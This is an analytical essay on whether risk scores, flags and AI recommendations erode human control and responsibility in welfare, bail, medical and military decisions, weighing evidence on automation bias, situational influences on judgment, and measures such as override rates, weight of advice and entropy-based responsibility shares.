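# Whether external influence undermines human control and responsibility for algorithm-assisted decisions

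## The question and the terms it needs

An algorithm-assisted decision is one that a human formally makes after seeing a score, ranking, alert or recommendation from a computer system. Welfare offices, courts, hospitals and armed forces all make such decisions. Almost everyone who studies them accepts that the system's output influences the person who sees it, but they disagree about whether that person still controls the decision and should be held responsible for it, and whether the answer changes when the decision is to use force.

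A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support. The system has marked the claimant with a red flag, "fraud risk: high", and proposes stopping payment. The claimant has changed address twice in a year. A letter from her landlord, two clicks away in the file, explains both moves. The caseworker has thirty more claims to get through before she can go home, and she approves the stop.

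A targeting officer at a military headquarters looks at an aerial image. Software has outlined one building and labelled it "probable weapons store". Lorries have stopped there at night. A week-old report in another database lists the building as a medical charity's depot. The officer has a few minutes to decide, and he approves the strike.

Suppose that both were mistaken, because the claim was honest and the building held medicines. Suppose also that each might have refused if the screen had looked different, for example with a small grey note instead of the red flag, or no outline around the building. Nobody forced them, and both had the authority to refuse. Both would probably say, sincerely, that the decision was theirs.

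### What the system does and what the human does

Military writers call the officer's software a decision-support system. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) explain in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that it differs from an autonomous weapon in how much power its design leaves to the human. The officer may accept, revise or reject the software's advice, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack a target with no further human step. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support to the 1970s, when such systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training systems on data. The caseworker's flag could come from either sort of system. She would easily understand a rule such as "two changes of address in a year", but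 a model trained on a hundred thousand old claims might raise the same flag for reasons that nobody in the office could state.

The word "formally" in the definition leaves open how much the human contributes. Some public decisions fall outside the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) describes how computer systems in several countries largely settle student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, leaving the officials who meet citizens little opportunity to change the result. Where no official can change it at all, the decision is automated rather than assisted. The caseworker can refuse, and the dispute is over how much control and responsibility that power gives her.

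A fraud score also covers only part of her decision. *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, a paper on AI in military operations, distinguishes judging what the situation is from choosing a course of action. "Fraud risk: high" concerns the facts of the claim. She must still decide whether to cut off someone who may lose their home as a result. A system that prints "stop payment" under the score combines the two steps. Similarly, the officer could accept that the building is probably a weapons store and still decide against bombing it.

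Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. In a well-known example from 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian but did not dispute the cruiser's identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains believed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

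The same entry stretches the term to cover too little reliance as well as too much. Its example is an operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. She had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them and failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose someone. The term is more useful if it covers only over-reliance, because ignoring warnings is the opposite failing, and correcting it might well make people too trusting.

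Whether the caseworker shows automation bias therefore depends on the landlord's letter. She followed the flag even though the letter in the file contradicted it. Without the letter, she would have been following poor advice in good faith, which is an error but not a bias. Even with the letter, a single case is weak evidence of bias, because on a busy afternoon she might have skipped reading it if there had been no flag.

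### Cause, control, blame, duty and liability

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an outcome, and arguments about the two cases go wrong when they switch from one relation to another. Causing an outcome takes very little. The officer, the programmer and the pilot all helped to cause the strike. Control is the ability to determine the outcome in light of the reasons for and against it, and a person who merely gives the last approval may not have it. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame or praise. A duty is something a person has to see to, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Legal liability is what the law attaches to conduct, and it can fall on a party that nobody blames. The benefits agency may have to repay the claimant with interest even though all its employees behaved decently.

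*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives an example of duty without direct control. Under United States Navy Regulations, a captain answers for her ship even when she is asleep in her cabin and her crew negligently cause a collision. The Navy removes her from command. She was not steering the ship, but she had a duty to build a crew that could keep a safe watch without her. Filler applies the same rule to commanders who delegate work to software. How much blame the captain deserves is a separate question, which depends on how she trained the crew and what she knew of their habits beforehand.

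An unlawful attack can make a state internationally responsible, as Amoroso and colleagues note, while individuals face international criminal responsibility to the extent that their conduct amounts to a war crime. The officer's government could therefore breach its obligations even if he has committed no crime.

Good records also do not settle who should answer for a decision. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system arrived at an output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for what followed. A log might record that the red flag appeared at 15.42 and that the caseworker approved the stop at 15.43. That would count against her, but rather less if the log also showed that her office allowed ninety seconds for each claim.

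### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, which *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2023) calls the received view. The person must have been in control of the actions that caused the outcome, and must have been in a position to know what she was doing. The Stanford entry lists three conditions because it separates freedom to choose from causal influence over the outcome. The two accounts differ mostly in how they divide the conditions, since someone who had no choice was not in control.

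On a thin reading of control, the caseworker had it because she was physically able to press the "refuse" button on her screen. On the fuller reading, she had control only if she could have based her decision on the landlord's letter. That depends partly on her workload and partly on how the flag affected her attention. Many philosophers would ask whether she kept her reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on them. The officer's position is similar but more constrained. He could have withheld approval, but he may have had no time to find a reason to do so.

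Knowledge is harder to assess than it looks, because both of them needed to know how far to trust the screen, not the truth about the claim or the building. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 16 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 honest claims, or 49. Of the 65 flags, 16 are correct, or about one in four. A caseworker who knows this will treat a red flag as a reason to open the file. One who has heard only that the system "catches 80 per cent of fraud", which is also true, may treat it as a reason to stop the payment.

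Real decision-makers often lack such figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges in several American states have used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated the probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Even with an overall accuracy rate, the officer would not know whether the label on this particular building is right. Filler describes an algorithm that learned in cities to mark certain behaviour as hostile, but in the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life.

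Ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, imagines a large metal shield that hides an injured man from a passer-by. Her judgment is sound, but she is not to blame for walking on because she could not see him. The officer resembles her if he had no access to the second database, but not if he skipped a routine check of it. The caseworker has the weaker excuse because the letter was two clicks away, though if a manager had told her never to open attachments on flagged claims, part of the blame would shift to the manager.

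Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as people gain experience with a technology. An early experimenter with computer worms, programs that copy themselves, released one that spread much faster than he had expected. The Stanford entry raises the question whether he was negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms, and remarks that nobody would accept the same excuse today. Offices and armies that have used flagging systems for years likewise have less room to plead surprise.

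Both conditions can be met to different degrees. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that the responsibility people assign to a human should match that human's ability and authority to control the system. The term "meaningful human control" refers to the requirement that humans have enough understanding of a system, and enough time and power over it, for its results to be properly theirs. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

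### Where influence comes from and how it works

An external influence is anything outside a person's own deliberation that changes what she decides. It can come from a cue in the surroundings, another person, an institution with its rules and targets, or an algorithm's output. These sources overlap in practice. The red flag is an algorithm's output in a colour that a designer chose, on a screen that an institution bought. One can still distinguish the sources by asking what would have to change for the influence to disappear. If a grey flag with the same score would not have influenced the caseworker, then the colour, which is a cue, influenced her. If she would have approved the stop because of a high score, whatever the flag's colour, the algorithm's output influenced her.

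Influences also differ in how they act on a decision. Some supply a reason to act, as a drowning child does for a nearby bystander in one of Warmke's examples. Some hide a reason, as the metal shield does. Others affect what a person does without being a reason. In another of Warmke's examples, a woman named Leigh stops to make change for a stranger outside a shop that sells cinnamon rolls. The smell probably makes her more helpful, although she never notices it and would not give it as a reason for helping. Each of the four sources can act in all three ways.

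| Source | Supplies a reason | Hides a reason | Moves without being a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Smoke in the corridor is a reason to leave the building | Noise drowns out a colleague's warning | The flag is red and not grey |
| Other person | A colleague has phoned the landlord and confirmed the letter | A colleague passes on the file without the letter | Everyone at the next desks approves quickly |
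| Institution | A rule protects medical sites from attack | The claim form has no field for a landlord's explanation | A chart on the wall ranks staff by cases closed |
| Algorithmic output | A flag that is often right is evidence of fraud | A ranked list puts the charity's depot report on its ninth page | The first estimate on the screen pulls the officer's own estimate towards it |

A single output can do all of this at once. The caseworker's flag is some evidence of fraud, indicating about a one in four chance on the figures above. It may also draw her attention away from the letter, and its colour may influence her more than a one in four chance justifies. Showing that she would have decided otherwise without the flag does not show that anything went wrong, because good evidence also changes decisions.

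### Two opposed conclusions

The baseline argument holds that outside forces already shape human decisions, so algorithmic influence removes little control that mattered. Without the flag, the caseworker would still have been influenced by her deadline and her colleagues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives a similar answer to critics of devices that steer behaviour. He argues that rules, norms and older artefacts already set conditions on what people can do. Heller (2023) offers a premise for a military version of the argument, although he writes about autonomous weapons and not advice. He argues that the accurate, rational and unemotional soldier assumed by critics of such weapons does not exist, because bias, emotion and bodily limits distort judgment in combat.

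The opposing claim is that the human's approval is empty because the decision was already made before the caseworker or officer looked at the screen. Amoroso and colleagues warn of human control that amounts to little more than clerical rubber-stamping. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee automated systems, describes support that improves safety by restricting what they can do and, in extreme cases, makes them scapegoats when something goes wrong.

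## How far cues and other people move decisions

The baseline argument depends on the premise that outside influences strongly affect human decisions even without computers. Most of the evidence comes from social psychology, the source of situationism, the view that minor features of a situation strongly affect what people do. Some of the best-known experiments behind this view have held up in later tests and others have not, so the premise looks well or poorly supported depending on which experiments one picks.

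### Pressure, hurry and bystanders

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began experiments at Yale University that he told volunteers were research on punishment and learning. The volunteer had to give a man in another room a shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising with every mistake. The man was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. The volunteer heard recorded reactions that went from a surprised "Ouch!" to screaming and banging on the wall, then silence from 330 volts. In the best-known version, as Warmke recounts in *Responsibility and Situationism*, 26 of 40 volunteers (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts.

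That 65 per cent is the share of volunteers who obeyed, not the size of the effect of the experimenter's urging. Measuring that effect would require comparing them with others who sat at the same machine and heard no urging. Still, it is hard to believe that two thirds of the volunteers would have gone so far unprompted.

Ethics boards later discouraged anyone from repeating the experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, addressed this by stopping at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. He chose that point because 79 per cent of Milgram's volunteers who passed it had continued to the end. His 70 subjects were 29 men and 41 women, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shocking study finds most will torture if ordered*. HealthDay's *Researcher finds most will inflict pain on others if prodded* reports that 70 per cent were ready to go on at 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per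 cent of Milgram's volunteers. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

If 79 per cent of Burger's willing subjects had also gone to the end, about 55 per cent of all his subjects would have reached 450 volts. This estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts today would then behave as people did in 1961. Elms (2009) therefore questions how far Burger's work replicates Milgram's, though he calls it the first published attempt at a close American replication in several decades. The work does show that willingness to continue past the first protest was not peculiar to the early 1960s. Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that seeing an accomplice defy the experimenter, in another version of Burger's study, did not significantly reduce obedience.

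People usually think Milgram's volunteers were obeying orders. Another interpretation is that they continued because they believed in the research and thought it worthwhile. Burger's experimenter had a script for volunteers who hesitated, which began mildly and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Only the last sentence sounds much like an order, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that everyone who heard it refused. This supports the second interpretation less strongly than it seems to, because the experimenter kept that sentence for people who had already resisted the milder ones, and they were the most likely to refuse whatever he said next.

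The two readings of the experiment lead to different conclusions about control. A volunteer who gave shocks for the sake of science was acting on a reason, even if a bad one. A caseworker who approves a stop because she thinks catching fraud protects honest claimants is also acting on a reason.

Hurry can affect decisions without any such belief. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson put seminary students under little, moderate or strong time pressure and sent them across a campus to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Each student passed a man slumped in an alley. Help was offered by 63 per cent of those under little pressure, 45 per cent of those under moderate pressure and 10 per cent of those under strong pressure. The differences are striking, but the experiment involved only 40 students. The most hurried group had ten, so two more offers of help would have raised its rate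 to 30 per cent.

In 1969, Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin tested how company affects people's willingness to help. Their subjects heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying that she could not move her foot. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent went to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with an accomplice who did nothing. Fischer and colleagues pooled the research in 2011, covering more than 7,700 participants, and found that other people's presence reduces helping, but on average by much less than in the 1969 experiment. Some of the effect may be sensible, since a stranger's calm is evidence, though poor, that nothing serious has happened.

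### Coins, smells and nudges

The experiments that philosophers quote most readily test influences that aren't evidence of anything. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the return slot of some public telephones and had an accomplice drop papers near each caller. Of the callers who found a dime, 88 per cent helped pick up the papers, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. Only 41 people took part. Blevins and Murphy in 1974, and Weyant and Clark in 1977, repeated the test and did not find the effect.

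Other studies of this kind report that smell and noise affect whether people help. Warmke's example of Leigh draws on a 1997 study by Baron, in which about a fifth of people passing a clothes shop would make change for a dollar, compared with 45 per cent of men and 61 per cent of women outside a shop selling cinnamon rolls or cookies. Matthews and Canon reported in 1975 that 80 per cent of passers-by helped a man with his arm in a cast to pick up his books, but only 16 per cent did when a lawnmower was running nearby. A lawnmower might keep people from noticing that anyone needs help, or make them want to get away, but the smell of cinnamon does neither. After what happened to the dime study, it would be rash to rely much on these figures until someone has repeated the studies with larger groups.

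Research on nudges offers a broader test because it covers hundreds of attempts to change behaviour by small means. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option, for instance by changing which option applies if a person does nothing. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined the published studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, according to their abstract as quoted by Data Colada, a blog on research methods. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread among individuals. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 places the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged.

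Two groups of critics soon argued that the figure mostly reflected publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies and leave out unsuccessful ones. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reviews the dispute. Szászi and colleagues used a model that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and their corrected average was almost exactly zero. Maier and colleagues averaged across several such models and got d = 0.04, which would place the average nudged person ahead of about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged.

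Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. If one nudge in ten had an effect of 0.4 and the other nine had none, the average would be 0.04. Data Colada argued that the studies differ so much that their average is meaningless, whether it is 0.43 or zero. Maier's group agreed in the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that this variety is an important issue, but stood by their letter.

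The correction has since produced a similar result for climate-related behaviour. In *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš (2025) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to make people's behaviour more climate-friendly. After adjusting for publication bias, they found no evidence of an average effect. Bartoš helped to develop the method, which Maier and colleagues also used, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Still, both analyses make it hard to claim that small changes in presentation generally control what people do. An office would have to test with its own screens and staff whether a red flag influences a caseworker more than a grey one.

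### Judges, dice and lunch

Professionals might resist irrelevant influences better than passers-by and students, who have little at stake and no training in the decision they face. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether German jurists resisted anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate. Participants read a criminal case, were given a suggested sentence and then gave their own. In one experiment, the suggestion came from someone with no standing in the case. In another, the researchers told participants that the suggestion had been produced by chance. In a third, participants threw dice that the researchers had loaded to show a total of three or nine.

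Jurists who rolled a nine with the dice proposed an average sentence of about eight months for a shoplifter, while those who rolled a three proposed about five. They had seen where the number came from, and legal experience did not weaken its effect. However, no real defendant was sentenced in the experiment, and a German judge hears two demands, first from the prosecution and then from the defence. The jurists rolled only one number, so their results cannot show whether the first or the last demand has more influence, or whether the two balance out. *Combined Anchoring*, a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, was designed to test this. Anchoring is not limited to jurists, since it also appears in experts' valuations of houses, in negotiations and in medical estimates.

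Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole, that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average and spent about six minutes on a case. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, but the rate then fell nearly to zero before returning to about 65 per cent after the break. This pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the gravity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments and the availability of a rehabilitation programme. They cautiously suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

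The result became famous as the "hungry judge" effect. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, documents how often writers on law use it to recommend artificial intelligence for the courts. They reason that even a biased algorithm can hardly do worse than judges whose decisions depend on when they last ate. This is perhaps the most popular form of the baseline argument, but Chatziathanasiou thinks the study is too weak to support it. He cites the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who remarked that if hunger were so powerful, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45".

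A more specific objection concerns the order of the cases, which Danziger and colleagues treated as unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court personnel and, in Chatziathanasiou's account, learned that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole at any hour. The original team answered in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011) that their result persisted after they added legal representation to the analysis, but Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not report how much smaller this made the effect.

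Even if cases came in random order, much of the pattern could still appear. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that would run past the break. Of every 100 cases in the simulation, 36 deserve a favourable ruling and 64 do not. With five minutes left, about four of the favourable cases (12 per cent) are short enough to fit, compared with about 29 of the unfavourable ones (46 per cent). If the judge takes only cases that fit, about 13 per cent of her last rulings before the break will be favourable, although she applies the same standard all day.

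Glöckner's simulated judge needs some clue to how long the next case will take, such as the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about it in advance. Without that clue, the simulated drop was only about 15 percentage points, and it came from the original team's decision to leave out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. Glöckner also concedes that his account cannot easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning. He concludes that the original study overestimates the effect, but does not claim that the effect is zero.

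Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole boards using new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings and found that the chance of parole fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over a session. Prisoners who appeared later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained when the researchers analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also found little support for several predictions of Glöckner's account.

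In 2011 the researchers wrote that, with rare exceptions, the order of cases depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The new paper instead cites officials who said that the prison service set the order at random, and adds that only about 40 per cent of prisoners had a lawyer. Both descriptions could be roughly true if late lawyers and late prison vans disrupted a random list, but the whole inference depends on what determined the order.

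Evidence from other judges is therefore more useful than further analysis of these judges. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) studied traffic courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, where the clerk and the lawyers on both sides confirmed that the order of cases was random. At arraignments, the short first hearings at which drivers enter a plea, the estimated dismissal rate for charges fell from about 30 per cent at the start of a session to under 18 per cent at the end. Trials showed no such decline, but far fewer charges went to trial, so the study could have missed a modest effect there. An arraignment took about a minute and a trial one to two hours, so the work of the caseworker with thirty claims left is much more like arraignments than trials.

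### From groups to individuals

An influence can change what many people do without leaving any of them unable to do otherwise. If a café raises its prices and four regular customers in ten stop buying coffee there, the price made a large difference, but all of them could still have bought a cup. Likewise, the large effect of hurry on the seminarians doesn't show that any of them was unable to stop. If we take the percentages at face value and assume that hurry never makes anyone more helpful, 10 students in 100 would stop whether hurried or not, 37 would walk past in either case, and 53 would stop only if they had time. Nobody faced both conditions, so the results don't show which group a particular student belongs to.

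Even for the 53, we can infer from the figures what they would have done in other circumstances, but not what they were able to do in these. A student who walked past because he was late may have seen the man, thought about stopping and decided against it. Or he may have been so intent on the time that he never took in what he saw. The results count both students the same way, though we would judge them differently. Warmke argues more generally that the studies do not show that their subjects could not have done otherwise. Philosophers dispute what else the studies show about a person's capacity to respond to reasons.

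An employer can learn from group figures without settling whether a particular employee could have acted differently. If a benefits office found that its staff stopped twice as many payments in the last hour of the day, it would have good reason to shorten the shift, even though the finding would not show that the caseworker could not have opened the landlord's letter at ten to five.

### Which influences have the best support

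The influence of irrelevant numbers has the strongest evidence of those considered here. The researchers decided who saw which number, so differences between the cases cannot explain the result, and the effect appears among professionals in several fields. The influence of passive bystanders ranks second. Many experiments support it, though the average effect is far smaller than Latané and Rodin's figures suggest. Pressure from an authority ranks third. Burger found nearly the same willingness more than forty years after Milgram, but it is unclear how much of it came from obedience and how much from belief in the research.

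How far into a working session a judge decides a case ranks below these influences. Favorable rulings fell by about 65 percentage points in the first Israeli study, 30 in the second and 12 in Arkansas, but nobody has shown that tiredness or hunger causes the drop. Hurry is a plausible influence, but Darley and Batson's experiment tested it on forty students. Nudges in general rank lower still because their average effect nearly vanishes after correction for publication bias, though particular nudges may well work. Finding a dime in a phone booth ranks last.

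The baseline argument should therefore rest on the effects of numbers and other people, not on those of coins and the smell of baking. This narrows the comparison with algorithmic advice, since a fraud score is also a number that a caseworker sees before deciding, and it carries her employer's authority.

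## How far algorithmic advice moves decisions, and how this is measured

People can err by following an algorithm's advice when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same study. The apparent strength of the algorithm's influence depends a good deal on what they measure.

### Overrides

The override rate is the share of cases in which the human decides against the recommendation. An office can calculate it from its logs, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right. In the invented fraud example, the system flags 65 of 1,000 claims, and 49 of the flags are wrong. A caseworker who opened every file and never made a mistake would override those 49 flags, or 75 per cent. If 19 in 20 flags were right, the same caseworker would override only 5 per cent. A rate of 5 per cent could therefore come from careful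 staff with a good system, or from careless staff who accept most of a bad system's wrong flags.

The rate also doesn't show how often the human would have agreed without the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that could separate such agreement from the effect of the advice. It took place in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge at a first hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the chance that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed a recommendation for everyone but showed it to the judge in only about half of the cases, chosen at random.

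In the interim data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge had not. The judge therefore overrode 24.5 per cent of the recommendations shown, but would have disagreed with about 30 per cent without seeing them. Showing the recommendation produced a net increase of between five and six matching decisions in every hundred.

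In the same data, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52 per cent after seeing it. When the tool recommended release on a signature, the rate of cash bail fell from 15 to 11 per cent. Overall, the judge required cash bail about a quarter of the time whether or not the judge saw the recommendation, so the tool had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did.

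### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate before the advice and another one after it. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a claim is fraudulent. The system puts the chance at 60 per cent, and she settles on 30. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it entirely.

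The best weight to give the advice depends on how accurate the person and the system usually are. If their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of h² / (h² + a²), where h is the typical size of the person's error and a is that of the system's. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is halfway between the person's and the system's. If the system's typical error is half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and a weight of 0.25 would be too low even though it might look like healthy independence.

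The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A caseworker who starts at 58, sees 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 2. If she had started at 60, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 can result from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the group copying the system while the other half ignored it.

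A high weight does not show that people treated the advice as evidence either. The German jurists who threw loaded dice gave no first estimate, but the two groups can still be compared. Their dice totals differed by six and their average sentences by about three months, so the number moved their sentences roughly halfway towards it, even though they knew it meant nothing. A fraud score with a weight of 0.5 would move decisions about as much as the dice did, although the score would deserve at least some of that weight.

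### The share that depends on the human

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) tried to measure how much of an outcome comes from the human. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy H of an outcome is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

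Their measure divides the uncertainty that remains about the final action Z, once one knows everything the automation sensed, concluded and recommended, by the total uncertainty about Z:

human share = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

If the system only says yes or no and the human makes the final choice, then Z is simply the human's choice, X. Writing Y for the system's output, the formula becomes

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

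Suppose a system recommends stopping payment in half of all cases and the caseworker also stops payment in half, so H(X), the entropy of her decisions, is 1 bit. She matches the system 90 per cent of the time, whichever option it recommends. For an observer who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Dividing this by H(X) gives her a share of 0.47. If she matches the system 99 per cent of the time, her share falls to 0.08. A caseworker who always did the opposite of the recommendation would have a share of 0, because an observer could still use the recommendation to predict all her decisions.

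A low share does not necessarily mean that the human deferred. A hypothetical radiologist reads scans, half of which show a tumour. She is right 99.5 per cent of the time and never looks at the hospital's software, which is equally accurate and makes errors independently of hers. The two agree on about 99 per cent of the scans, so her share is 0.08. A colleague who copies the software's answer 99 times in 100 without opening the scans would have the same share. If the software started to fail, the radiologist's answers would immediately differ from the software's, but most of her colleague's would still match.

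The formula measures how well the recommendation predicts the decision, so it cannot separate influence from agreement. Douer and Meyer note that it is related to Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how well one variable predicts another, and in the yes-or-no case the human share is exactly 1 minus that coefficient. With the Dane County figures, the judge's share is about 0.83 when the judge sees the recommendation and about 0.91 when the judge does not. The second figure should be 1, because a judge cannot defer to a recommendation he or she hasn't seen. The 0.09 gap presumably arises because the judge and the tool both relied on the arrested person's record. Only the drop from 0.91 to 0.83 can be due to the advice.

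The measure can show something narrower, which is whether a human in the process changes the results. If two radiologists both agree with the software on 99 per cent of scans, removing either would change few diagnoses. An engineer can use this to decide whether a human check is worth its cost. Douer and Meyer also point out that the share is an average over many cases, so it cannot show how far a particular officer was responsible for a particular strike. Their model assumes that neither human nor machine changes over time, so it leaves out learning and fatigue.

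### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

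Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that viewing the recommendations was optional and that about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to do so.

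The 14 points are the difference between physicians who received sound advice and physicians who received partly unsound advice, so they do not show how much advice damaged the physicians' own judgment. Some physicians would have missed a diagnosis without help but made it with a correct recommendation. They lower the score of the group with flawed advice even though they had no correct judgment to abandon. To find out how often advice displaces a correct judgment, researchers have to record the physicians' judgment before they see the advice.

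Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's answer. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the model's answer with links to its medical sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

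The average gain does not show how the physicians responded to good and bad advice. They switched to the model's answer in 64 per cent of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer in 65 per cent of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians did not show the blanket deference that the term automation bias suggests. Both figures changed sharply depending on whether the physicians thought that the sources supported the model's answer.

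| The physician's view of the sources | Took right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77 per cent) | 8 of 23 (35 per cent) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34 per cent) | 23 of 25 (92 per cent) |

The right-hand column is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians' opinions of the sources were also not randomly assigned. A physician who was already starting to agree with the model's answer may have judged the sources more favorably for that reason, and in that case the apparent support did not cause the switch.

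*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by the developers of a program that reads samples of lung tissue, reported far less harm. In their trial, pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But this could happen only when the program was wrong, which it was 120 times, and 12 out of 120 is 10 per cent. Even this figure is probably too low, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong by themselves, and those cases could not count as harm.

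How readily people accept wrong advice may depend on how often the advice is wrong. The program erred in about 2 per cent of observations, while the Pakistani trial had errors in half of the recommendations. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which came with at least one false alarm from the software. Experimenters need many errors to measure anything with so few participants. But people who see an error in every other case have much more reason to become suspicious than a pathologist who sees one in fifty, so the experiments could understate how readily people accept a rare mistake in ordinary work.

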